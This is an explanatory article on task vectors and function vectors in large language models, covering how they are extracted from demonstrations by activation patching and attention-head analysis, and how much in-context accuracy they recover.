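# Task vectors in large language models: extracting a task from demonstrations and injecting it into hidden states

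## What a task vector is

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers copy from a large language model while it processes worked examples of a task. When they later put those numbers back into the same model at the right place, with no examples in the prompt, the model often does the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave the term this meaning in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*.

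Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the model continues with "Yellow", although nobody has told it to name colours. Doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, is *in-context learning*. Each worked pair, such as Apple → Red, is a *demonstration*, and Corn, the new input, is the *query*. The arrow between input and output is the *separator token*. A token is the unit of text that a model reads, either a word or a piece of one; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. The separator matters because the prompt ends with the arrow after Corn, and the model has to produce its answer at that position.

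This kind of learning makes no lasting change to the model. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes it as two loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the model's weights over a broad spread of tasks. The inner loop runs when somebody uses the finished model, and it adapts only the model's internal representations to the examples at hand. So whatever the model has learned from Apple and Lime must be in the temporary numbers it computes for this prompt, and one would look for a task vector there.

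### Hidden states

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a vector and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's *hidden state*. Layers do not write this vector afresh. They add to it. In the notation of Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

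$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$-th *attention head* in that layer. This is the residual update. If one unrolls it, a hidden state is just the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream.

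Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head at the final arrow gives a weight to every token up to that point, mixes transformed versions of the tokens' hidden states in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the arrow's own hidden state. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up, so researchers can pick out a few heads and sum only their outputs.

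An attention head can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. The arrow after Corn can therefore draw on both demonstrations, while the arrow after Apple can draw only on Apple, so its hidden states are the same as if the whole prompt had been "Apple →". The model still makes a prediction at that first arrow, as it does at every token, but it has very little information to base it on.

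*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) describes a now common design in which each attention or feed-forward block works on a copy of the hidden state that the model has first rescaled to a standard size. The block therefore responds to the vector's direction and not to its length. The model then adds the block's output to the original, unscaled vector, so a hidden state made ten times longer receives the same update but turns only about a tenth as far.

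After the last layer, the hidden state of the last token fixes the model's prediction. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write the probability of a next token $u$ after a prompt $p$ as

$$P(u \mid p) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,h(p)\big)_u$$

where $h(p)$ is that final state, $W$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. By this point everything that the demonstrations contribute has to be in the arrow's vector, because the model reads the answer off nothing else. Lower down there is no such guarantee. The information might still lie scattered over "Red" and "Green", waiting for some later head to fetch it. Whether a compact version of the task already sits at the arrow halfway up the stack is an empirical question,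 and the way to settle it is to interfere.

### Activation patching

Interpretability researchers often intervene in a model's computation with a standard method called *activation patching*. They save an activation (any value that the model computes on the way to its output, including hidden states) from one run and write it over the corresponding activation in another. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *PatchLens* with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one layer and one token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", the copied vector was enough to produce that answer in the new context. If the model still answers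 "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. In practice, researchers repeat this across all layers and positions, and across many pairs of prompts.

It is easy to conclude too much from a successful patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two experiments. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction, to break a working run, tests whether it is *necessary*. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one does no harm. If a late component depends on three earlier ones, patching the late one restores the behaviour because its activation already includes their contributions, so the experimenter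 may overlook the earlier three. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds for the prompts tested and does not support claims about behaviour on others.

Inserting a task vector tests whether the vector is sufficient for the model to do the task. The vector comes from a run in which the model can do the task and is inserted into a run in which the model mostly cannot.

### Three runs

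The blog post *Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* shows the whole procedure with a small example in Llama 2. The task is to give a country's capital.

| Run | What the model reads | What the experimenter does | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | France → | Nothing | Italy |
| In-context | Egypt → Cairo, Norway → Oslo, Estonia → | Saves the last arrow's hidden state after layer 14 | Tallinn |
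| Zero-shot with injection | France → | Overwrites the arrow's hidden state after layer 14 with the saved one | Paris |

*Zero-shot* means the prompt contains the query but no demonstrations. Given only "France →", the model treats the arrow as part of a list of countries, or something similar, and outputs another country. Injecting the saved vector changes how the model treats the arrow.

The patched model answers "Paris", even though the vector came from an arrow at which the model was about to produce "Tallinn". Patching at the top of the stack would produce "Tallinn", because the final hidden state alone determines the output. At the bottom, before any attention head has acted, the vector represents only an arrow, so swapping one arrow for another would leave the output as "Italy". Somewhere in between, the vector seems to encode "give the capital" without yet specifying Tallinn. This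 is a single query, and the post's author chose layer 14 partly by trying several layers on the chosen examples. In the saved run, Estonia stands in for the real query, a device that the 2023 procedure uses systematically.

Hendel and colleagues put the idea as a general claim. Write $T([S, x])$ for the output of the transformer $T$ on demonstrations $S$ followed by a query $x$. Their hypothesis is that

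$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the part of the computation that compresses the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$, called the task vector. The other part, $f$, applies the task vector to the query without using the demonstrations again.

Attention gives every layer access to both $S$ and $x$, so the model could in principle work without ever forming a summary of the task that is separate from the query. It could instead compare Corn with Apple and Lime each time and rely more on whichever is closer, as in nearest-neighbour classification. If in-context learning worked this way, a vector computed without access to the real query should not be able to replace the demonstrations.

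An injected task vector can largely replace the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues compared ordinary in-context learning, a zero-shot run with an injected vector, and a plain zero-shot run. They used seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 tasks, including translating single words, forming plurals, naming capitals and finding the next letter of the alphabet. The zero-shot run with an injected vector kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the plain zero-shot run reached only 10–20%. These tasks are easy and have one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues note that harder ones may need more than one vector.

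Todd and colleagues found the same broad pattern in the same year with a different method. They built a "function vector" from the outputs of selected attention heads and added it to the hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the state. On six tasks, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters went from 8.2% correct zero-shot to 83.8% with the vector. The much smaller GPT-J went from 5.5% to 57.5%. The two scores with the vector count only queries that the model got right when it had ten demonstrations, so they are best read as the share of in-context performance that the vector recovers. For GPT-J, the vector fails to recover a good deal of that performance.

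One reason to use this third kind of run, even though the demonstrations themselves do better, is that it saves computation or memory. A model that answers a thousand queries with thirty demonstrations in front of each must either process the thirty a thousand times or, as Kwon and colleagues point out, keep their activations in memory. A task vector is no longer than one hidden state, which has some hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model processes the demonstrations once to produce the vector, which is then stored, and each later prompt needs to contain only the query.

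The other reason is curiosity about what the model does with examples. A popular theory, which Kwon and colleagues take as their starting point, treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden task $v$:

$$P(y \mid x, S) = \int P(y \mid x, v)\, P(v \mid S)\, dv$$

Under this formula, the demonstrations make some tasks more plausible than others, and the model's answer $y$ is an average of the answers it would give under each task, weighted by plausibility. The demonstrations affect the answer only through $v$. If this is roughly right, the activations should contain something that represents $v$, and a vector that can replace the demonstrations is a natural candidate.

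These two aims require different evidence. A vector that produces the right answers, however it does so, is enough for someone who wants to save computation, but not for someone who wants to know how the model represents a task. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out that a vector that induces the task need not capture the whole mechanism by which the model learns from its context. Most disputes about task vectors involve this same distinction between what is sufficient and what is necessary.

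### Other vectors with similar names

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) coined the term "task vector" in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* for a difference between two sets of model weights. They train a model further on a task and subtract the old weights from the new, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. They can then scale $\tau$ and add it to a model or subtract it. When they trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Such a vector has one entry for every weight in the model, requires training, and changes the model for every prompt until it is undone. Hendel and colleagues knew of this earlier use and chose the same name because the motivation was similar. They also write their vector as $\theta$, which Ilharco and colleagues use for weights. Both senses are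 still in use, but from here on, "task vector" always means the kind that comes from activations.

Soft prompts are closer to task vectors. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, leave the model's weights unchanged and place a few extra vectors before the input. The model processes these vectors like tokens, but they don't correspond to actual words. In the largest T5 model, five of them contain 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion in a retrained copy of the model. These numbers are learned from labelled examples, over 30,000 training steps in their experiments, whereas a task vector in the original sense comes from a single pass over a handful of demonstrations. Some later methods do train or fit their task vectors, which makes them harder to distinguish from soft prompts.

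Task vectors are most easily confused with steering vectors, because the arithmetic can be identical. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the usual method. The steering vector $v$ is the difference between the average hidden state for texts that show some trait, such as joy or sycophancy, and the average for texts that do not. While the model writes, its hidden state $h$ is replaced by $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Some papers, such as *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, use "steering vector" more broadly, to include task vectors and function vectors.

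Unlike a steering vector, a task vector has to leave the answer dependent on the query. A steering vector for joy succeeds if the text becomes more joyful, whatever the prompt was about. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering strongly enough towards joy put words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens, and they proved that the prompt stops mattering in the limit of increasing strength. A capital-city vector that behaved this way would be useless, because it has to produce Paris for France and Cairo for Egypt.

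## Extracting the vector with a pseudo sample

A task vector has to work for queries that nobody had in mind when extracting it, but a language model does not produce a separate summary of its demonstrations. The final arrow is the obvious place to look for one, but its hidden state can draw on the query before it as well as on the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues, whose method most later work adapts, dealt with this problem by replacing that query with a different one during extraction.

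Hendel and colleagues took their framing from learning theory. A *hypothesis class* is a set of functions that share one formula and differ only in their parameters. For example, linear classifiers have the form $h(x;\theta)=\theta\cdot x$, and learning one means using the training data to pick $\theta$. In Hendel and colleagues' formula $f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$, the task vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$ corresponds to $\theta$, so they also write it as $\theta(S)$. In their account, the layers up to some layer $L$ implement $\mathcal{A}$ by computing $\theta$ at the arrow, and the layers above $L$ implement $f$ by applying $\theta$ to the query.

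An ordinary run doesn't enforce this division. The arrow can attend to the query below layer $L$, so $\theta$ may contain parts of the query. It can also still attend to the demonstrations above layer $L$, so $f$ may use them directly. The procedure has to prevent both.

### The procedure

Take the demonstrations Apple → Red and Lime → Green, with Corn as the real query.

1. Add a *pseudo sample* $x'$ to the demonstrations. This is another input of the same kind, here Plum, followed by the separator. The prompt becomes "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
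2. Run the model on this prompt and save the last arrow's hidden state after layer $L$. This is $\theta$.
3. Start a second run on the real query alone, "Corn →".
4. At layer $L$, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read off the next token.

If $h_L(p)$ stands for the last token's hidden state after layer $L$ on a prompt $p$, the whole method is

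$$\theta = h_L([S, x', \rightarrow]), \qquad \hat{y} = T\big([x, \rightarrow];\; h_L \leftarrow \theta\big)$$

where the arrow inside the second bracket pair marks the overwriting.

The upper layers get the query from Corn's hidden states, which step 4 leaves unchanged. Any other token could replace the arrow in "Corn →", because Corn comes before the arrow and cannot attend to it, and the experimenter discards the arrow's state at layer $L$. Leaving $S$ out of the second run has nearly the same effect as keeping it and blocking the upper layers' attention to it, except that the tokens' positions differ.

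### Why the real query needs a stand-in

If $\theta$ were extracted from "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", without a pseudo sample, the saved state might already contain "Yellow". Injecting it into "Corn →" would then produce the right answer only because the upper layers had passed on what the lower layers worked out with the demonstrations in view. With Plum as the pseudo sample, Corn never appears in the run that produces $\theta$, so whatever makes the answer right for Corn must come from the second run.

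A more direct way to keep the query out is to leave it in the prompt and block the arrow's attention to it. Hendel and colleagues tried this and report that it worked poorly, but they give no figures or explanation. Perhaps a model trained on ordinary text handles an arrow poorly when the arrow cannot attend to the word before it. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, suspect that large pretrained models use the arrow's usual meaning, "maps to", as an anchor for summarising the task. If so, the arrow might be a poor source for that summary when it has nothing to map.

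Using a pseudo sample makes the vector independent of the real query, but the vector still depends on $x'$ as well as $S$. It could therefore contain information specific to $x'$, such as something about plums. *Beyond Plain Demos* (2025), a paper on detecting Alzheimer's disease, raises this problem, arguing that injection can overfit to the peculiarities of the pseudo sample. Judging how serious the problem is requires evidence about what the vector contains.

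### Choosing the layer

The layer $L$ is the method's only free parameter. Hendel and colleagues measure accuracy at each layer on a development set (labelled examples separate from the test set) and choose the best. The method therefore uses labelled examples beyond the demonstrations, although it involves no training. Accuracy peaks at an intermediate layer in every model, and the peak comes at a similar layer in the three LLaMA models even though they have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

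The capital-city example already suggested that the best layer lies somewhere between the bottom of the stack and the top. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured what happens on the way up. For each of several tasks they built 100 prompts, normally with 15 demonstrations, and took the final arrow's hidden state at every layer. They then compared how far the states for one task scatter with how far apart the tasks are:

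$$\mathrm{TDNV}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{var}_{t'}^{(\ell)}}{2\,\lVert \bar{h}_t^{(\ell)} - \bar{h}_{t'}^{(\ell)} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the mean state for task $t$ at layer $\ell$, and $\mathrm{var}_t^{(\ell)}$ is the average squared distance of that task's states from that mean. A low value means tight clusters that lie far apart. The value falls and then rises from the early layers to the late ones. Jiang and colleagues found this U shape in several transformers and in Mamba, which has no attention. The curve is flat in a model with random weights, so the pattern comes from training.

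They also measured accuracy after injecting the state from each layer, and *early-exit accuracy*, which is how often applying the model's final output step directly to an intermediate state gives the right answer. On the way down the U, injection accuracy rises while early-exit accuracy stays low. Past the bottom, injection accuracy falls and early-exit accuracy rises quickly. So the best layer is roughly the last one at which the vector contains the task but has not yet begun to turn into a particular answer. The bottom of the U coincides with the best injection layer, so one can choose $L$ without any trial injections, although this requires vectors from several tasks.

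The best layer depends on the task, so "the middle" is only a loose description. In Llama-3 8B, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, got the best results at layer 14 for copying or adding two numbers, but at layer 19 for writing a number out in German, French or Italian. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that a three-layer model held the task vector for linear regression mostly at its second layer, while the best layer for a modular arithmetic task in a deeper model was near the end. Using one layer for all tasks is therefore a compromise, and a vector may fail to recover some of the accuracy only because $L$ was chosen badly for that task.

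### What injection recovers, task by task

The 18 tasks of the 2023 experiment comprise six on letters and lists, four directions of translation between English and French or Spanish, four on grammar and word meaning, and four on facts about places and people. The models are LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, GPT-J with 6 billion, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The 80–90% of in-context accuracy that injection keeps is an average over all of these tasks, and underneath it they differ a good deal. These are some of the accuracies that Hendel and colleagues report for LLaMA 13B:

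| Task | Zero-shot | With injected vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

For past tenses, the vector works as well as the demonstrations. For the next letter, it works slightly better than the demonstrations in all three LLaMA models, which is odd if the vector is a compressed and therefore poorer version of them. The "first item of a list" task barely tests the vector, because LLaMA 13B gets it right 77% of the time with neither demonstrations nor a vector, and the 30B model does so 96% of the time.

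The loss in accuracy varies widely around the average. Pythia 2.8B translates English words into Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations but only 26% with the vector, while its accuracy from Spanish into English falls by just six points. GPT-J converts capital letters to lower case perfectly from demonstrations but with only 46% accuracy with the vector. Anyone using a task vector in practice would therefore need to test it on their own task and model rather than rely on the 80–90% figure.

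The main result replicates. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, extracted vectors from ten demonstrations in Llama-13B and raised average zero-shot accuracy from 10% to 72%. They reached 86% on the algorithmic tasks and 69% on the factual ones. The average also includes two-way mappings, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase, and the method fails on these.

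### Setting the vector against the prompt

In the procedure above, the second run contains no demonstrations, so $f$ must rely on $\theta$. In ordinary in-context learning, the demonstrations are still present, and the upper layers might use them directly instead. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model demonstrations of one task, A, and then overwriting the final arrow's state with a vector from another task, B, which takes the same kind of input.

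| Task A, in the prompt | Task B, in the injected vector | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly follows the vector. In the third row, the prompt contains many pairs like go → went, but the model answers with forms like "going" 95% of the time.

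However, the three rows are not equally good evidence. Overwriting the arrow deletes whatever it had gathered about task A and also puts in task B. For the list tasks, the deletion alone might explain the result, because the LLaMA models tend to give the first item of a list anyway when they have no instructions. The gerund row does not have this problem, because the LLaMA models score zero on gerunds without demonstrations, so the gerunds must come from the vector.

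In the first two rows, more than a fifth of the answers are wrong for task B. Hendel and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations of task A, still in the prompt, may be part of the reason. The published figures do not show how many of the wrong answers were right for task A, which would be the most direct evidence of whether the upper layers still use the demonstrations. The test therefore supports the claim that when the arrow already holds a task at layer $L$, the layers above mostly use that task rather than the examples.

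### Reading the vector as words

Hendel and colleagues also tried to interpret $\theta$ using *vocabulary projection*, which treats an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one and finds the tokens it would make most likely. For LLaMA 13B, some of these tokens describe the task, even though the words were not in the prompts. The vector for French-to-English translation has "English" among its top ten tokens and "translate" among its top twenty. The previous-letter task produces "alphabet" and "preceding", and the capitals task produces "capital" and "cities".

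But these words are a selection. The top ten for French-to-English also include "Mason", "immer" and "Santi". In Pythia 12B the projection for the capitals task begins "the, in, a, C, N, B", and GPT-J's list for French-to-English has "other", "name", "true" and "money". GPT-J's lists for two other tasks make more sense, but they contain typical answers rather than descriptions of the task: "London", "Paris" and "Berlin" for capitals, and "getting", "storing" and "working" for gerunds. The method also applies an output step designed for the last layer to a vector from the middle of the stack, so an unreadable list is little evidence either way about whether the vector contains the task. The vector may well contain it in a form that later layers can use but that has no simple counterpart in words. The readable lists do show that some vectors contain information about the task or its outputs.

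### How far the vector depends on the pseudo sample

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should not depend much on the choice of demonstrations or pseudo sample. To check this, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, with different demonstrations and a different pseudo sample each time. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Each task forms its own cluster, and related tasks lie near each other. t-SNE can distort distances, but they also compared distances in the original space, where vectors for the same task are closer together than vectors for different tasks.

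The type of input cannot fully explain the clusters. It could explain why the capitals and French-to-English vectors separate, since the pseudo sample is a country for one task and a French word for the other. But the next-letter and previous-letter tasks both take letters and still form separate clusters. Jiang and colleagues controlled for the input more strictly by using the same query in all their letter tasks and changing only the demonstrations. With no demonstrations, any two of these tasks therefore produce the same vector. As demonstrations are added, the vectors for each task move in a consistent direction specific to that task.

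So the demonstrations separate the vectors of different tasks, but neither result shows that the pseudo sample is unimportant. Hendel and colleagues changed $S$ and $x'$ together, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the scatter within a cluster. Distance is also a poor guide to effect, because a component that is small compared with the gaps between tasks could still cause a wrong answer. A more direct experiment would keep the demonstrations fixed, change only the pseudo sample, inject each of the resulting vectors and compare accuracy, but the 2023 paper does not report one.

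The accuracy results suggest that Plum does not dominate the vector. If it did, the model would give the colour of plums when asked about corn, and it would not reach 80–90% of in-context accuracy. The pseudo sample could still account for some of the missing 10–20%.

The obvious remedy is to use many pseudo samples and average. As a rough picture, suppose that the vector is a sum of a part from the demonstrations and a part from the pseudo sample:

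$$\theta(S, x') = a(S) + b(x')$$

Averaging over $M$ independently chosen pseudo samples leaves $a(S)$ unchanged and replaces $b(x')$ with its sample mean, whose variance is proportional to $1/M$. The contribution of anything specific to plums shrinks as $M$ grows, but features that all the pseudo samples share remain, such as being fruit or single English words. This may be harmless if the real queries are of the same kind, but less so if they are not.

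Averaging has become normal practice. Xiong, Cai and colleagues average the final separator's state over 100 prompts, each with 60 demonstrations and its own query. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes averaging over several prompts as the typical way to collect task vectors. Jiang and colleagues compared individual vectors with their mean, taken over different demonstrations and different queries. The mean consistently gave higher accuracy, even though combining states from different queries might have blurred the task information. This suggests that individual vectors contain something specific to their own prompt that lowers accuracy. Because the experiment averages over demonstrations and queries together, it does not show which of them is responsible.

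More demonstrations also help, for a related reason. Jiang and colleagues split the vector from prompt $i$ with $K$ demonstrations into three terms:

$$h_i(K) = \mu(\infty) + \big[\mu(K) - \mu(\infty)\big] + \big[h_i(K) - \mu(K)\big]$$

The first term is the ideal vector that unlimited demonstrations would give on average. The second is the bias from having only $K$ demonstrations, and the third is the variation between prompts. In the paper's measurements, the size of the bias and the variance both fall roughly as $1/K$. The paper also proves this for a simplified attention layer.

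Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, go further and subtract the query's contribution before averaging. For each of 256 queries they run the model twice, once with the task information in front of the query and once with the query alone, and take the difference between the two final hidden states:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_{S,i} - h_{\varnothing,i}\big)$$

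In the rough picture above, the term $b(x')$ now cancels completely, including the part that all the queries share. Real hidden states are not simple sums, so some of the query's effect will remain through its interaction with the demonstrations, and the averaging has to deal with that. The result is a change in the hidden state rather than a hidden state itself, so Horiba and colleagues add it to the arrow's existing state, whereas the 2023 method would overwrite that state.

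The most pointed criticism of the idea that the vector is free of the query comes from work on small models. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic tasks such as linear regression, where each prompt has its own hidden weights $w$ and the model must predict $w \cdot x$. Injecting a vector gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, against about 1.2 for random guessing, so the vector contained the task. But it did worse than the demonstrations, and they describe such vectors as "often weak and entangled with information from input queries". This is evidence that a transformer can learn in context without keeping the task and the input separate. It doesn't measure the pseudo sample's influence in a large language model, because they read their vectors from output tokens and used no pseudo sample.

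Their remedy was to change the training. Alongside the usual loss for predicting the next output, they added a second one:

$$\ell\big(f(x_{\text{test}}),\, M([z, x_{\text{test}}]; \tau)\big)$$

During training, an extra loss penalises the model for wrong answers when the hidden state $\tau$, taken from a layer fixed in advance, is injected into a run that contains only a placeholder token $z$ and a freshly drawn input $x_{\text{test}}$. Information about the earlier inputs doesn't help with the new one, so the loss encourages the model to leave it out of $\tau$. In eight-layer models with ordinary training, injection did hardly better than chance. With the extra loss, it came close to in-context accuracy, provided that the chosen layer was not one of the first. Training therefore may or may not produce a clean split between task and query. The 80–90% figure suggests that ordinary language-model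 training comes close to producing one, at least for simple tasks.

### Simple tasks and one-token answers

Hendel and colleagues left open whether a single vector would be enough for tasks such as arithmetic reasoning. Later results suggest that it often isn't. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested current models on tasks ranging from translation to mathematics problems. Task vectors recovered much of the benefit of demonstrations on word-level tasks and on simple ones like capitalisation. Fixed vectors, which don't change with the input, failed when the answer required several steps of reasoning about the input. Earlier work also covered a narrow range of tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) considered existing benchmarks too small for general conclusions and assembled 3,096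 tasks with 30 input-output pairs each.

The restriction to one-token answers matters because the procedure patches a single position, the arrow, and reads the answer from it. The model would have to produce a second token at a new, unpatched position. It could pick up the task there only by attending to the arrow's upper layers or by guessing from the first token. The 2023 results do not show how well this works.

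Hendel and colleagues also do not explain how the model forms the vector or how the later layers use it. Overwriting the whole hidden state can reveal little about either, because that state combines the contributions of every component up to layer $L$. Finding out which components supply the task requires separating these contributions, as Todd and colleagues did for their function vectors.

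## Building the vector from attention heads

In a paper that came out in 2023 and appeared at a conference in 2024, Todd and colleagues began, like Hendel and colleagues, with whole hidden states. They ran GPT-J on prompts that demonstrate antonyms, averaged the last token's hidden state after layer 12, and added the average to the last token's state in zero-shot runs. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains the task to some extent, but it also contains everything else the prompts share, such as their layout. In the rest of the paper, they try to isolate the part that represents the task.

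They looked for that part in the attention heads, because whatever the last token gets from the demonstrations must come through them.

### Scoring a head with shuffled labels

The method is called *causal mediation analysis*. It measures how much of the demonstrations' effect on the answer passes through a given head. For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues take a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts, each with ten demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly. They then compute the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ at the last token:

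$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Each prompt ends with its own query, and averaging over 100 prompts dilutes whatever is specific to one of them.

Next they spoil the demonstrations by shuffling the outputs. An antonym prompt might now run "big → dry, wet → fast, slow → small, up →". The words and the layout are unchanged, but the pairs no longer follow a rule, so the model is less likely to answer "down". While the model processes this shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, the experimenters replace one head's output with its average from the good prompts. The resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$ is the head's *causal indirect effect*:

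$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. The head's *average indirect effect* is the mean of this rise, taken first over the 25 shuffled prompts of each task and then over the tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p}}\big[\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\big]\Big]$$

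The inner $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the mean over one task's shuffled prompts, and the outer one for the mean over tasks.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for one head, two tasks and two shuffled prompts per task:

| Task | Right answer | Probability, shuffled prompt | Probability, head restored | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | down | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Antonym | cold | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
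| Capital | Paris | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Capital | Oslo | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The mean effect is 0.06 for antonyms and 0.04 for capitals, so the head's average indirect effect is 0.05. Among real heads, the strongest in GPT-J scores about 0.053, and the strongest in Llama 2 70B about 0.037.

Shuffled prompts are a fairly demanding baseline because they still contain outputs of the right kind, so a head that encodes only the type of answer, such as city names, should score low. But a model can sometimes infer the task despite the shuffling. GPT-J answers 39.1% of queries correctly with shuffled labels, which leaves less room for any head to improve the result.

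Since no head does much alone, Todd and colleagues take the highest-scoring ones as a set $\mathcal{A}$ and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The set contains 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, or about 2% in each case. In GPT-J, using more than ten heads brought little further improvement on most tasks. Every task uses the same heads, but their average outputs differ by task. To use the vector, one adds it to the last token's hidden state, $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$, about a third of the way through the model's layers (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J).

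### What the function vector recovers

The main test covers six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capitals, translating English words into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. Todd and colleagues report these average accuracies:

| Model | What they add | Shuffled labels | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J | Average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
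| GPT-J | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | Nothing | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX | Function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | Nothing | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These scores again count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations. Without this filter, GPT-J's results dropped slightly on a few tasks and otherwise stayed about the same.

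In the zero-shot test on GPT-J, the function vector scores 57.5% and the average hidden state scores 9.5%. This supports the idea that a few heads supply the task and that the rest of the state interferes. The result is weaker evidence against Hendel and colleagues' method, which overwrites the state instead of adding to it and picks the layer by accuracy. The scores in the table come from layer 9, whereas the average state's 24.3% on antonyms came from layer 12.

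On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot scores with the function vector were lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on four tasks: lowercasing a word's first letter, naming an athlete's sport, giving synonyms, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Later methods that fit or train the vector aim partly to fix this weakness on classification.

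### Other templates and ordinary sentences

The vectors come from prompts that put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output. A vector that depended on this layout would be of limited use, so Todd and colleagues tried 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …" and "x: … f(x): …". On these templates, GPT-J's average zero-shot accuracy over the six tasks was 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. The 40.0% is lower than the 57.5% for the original template, and the results varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

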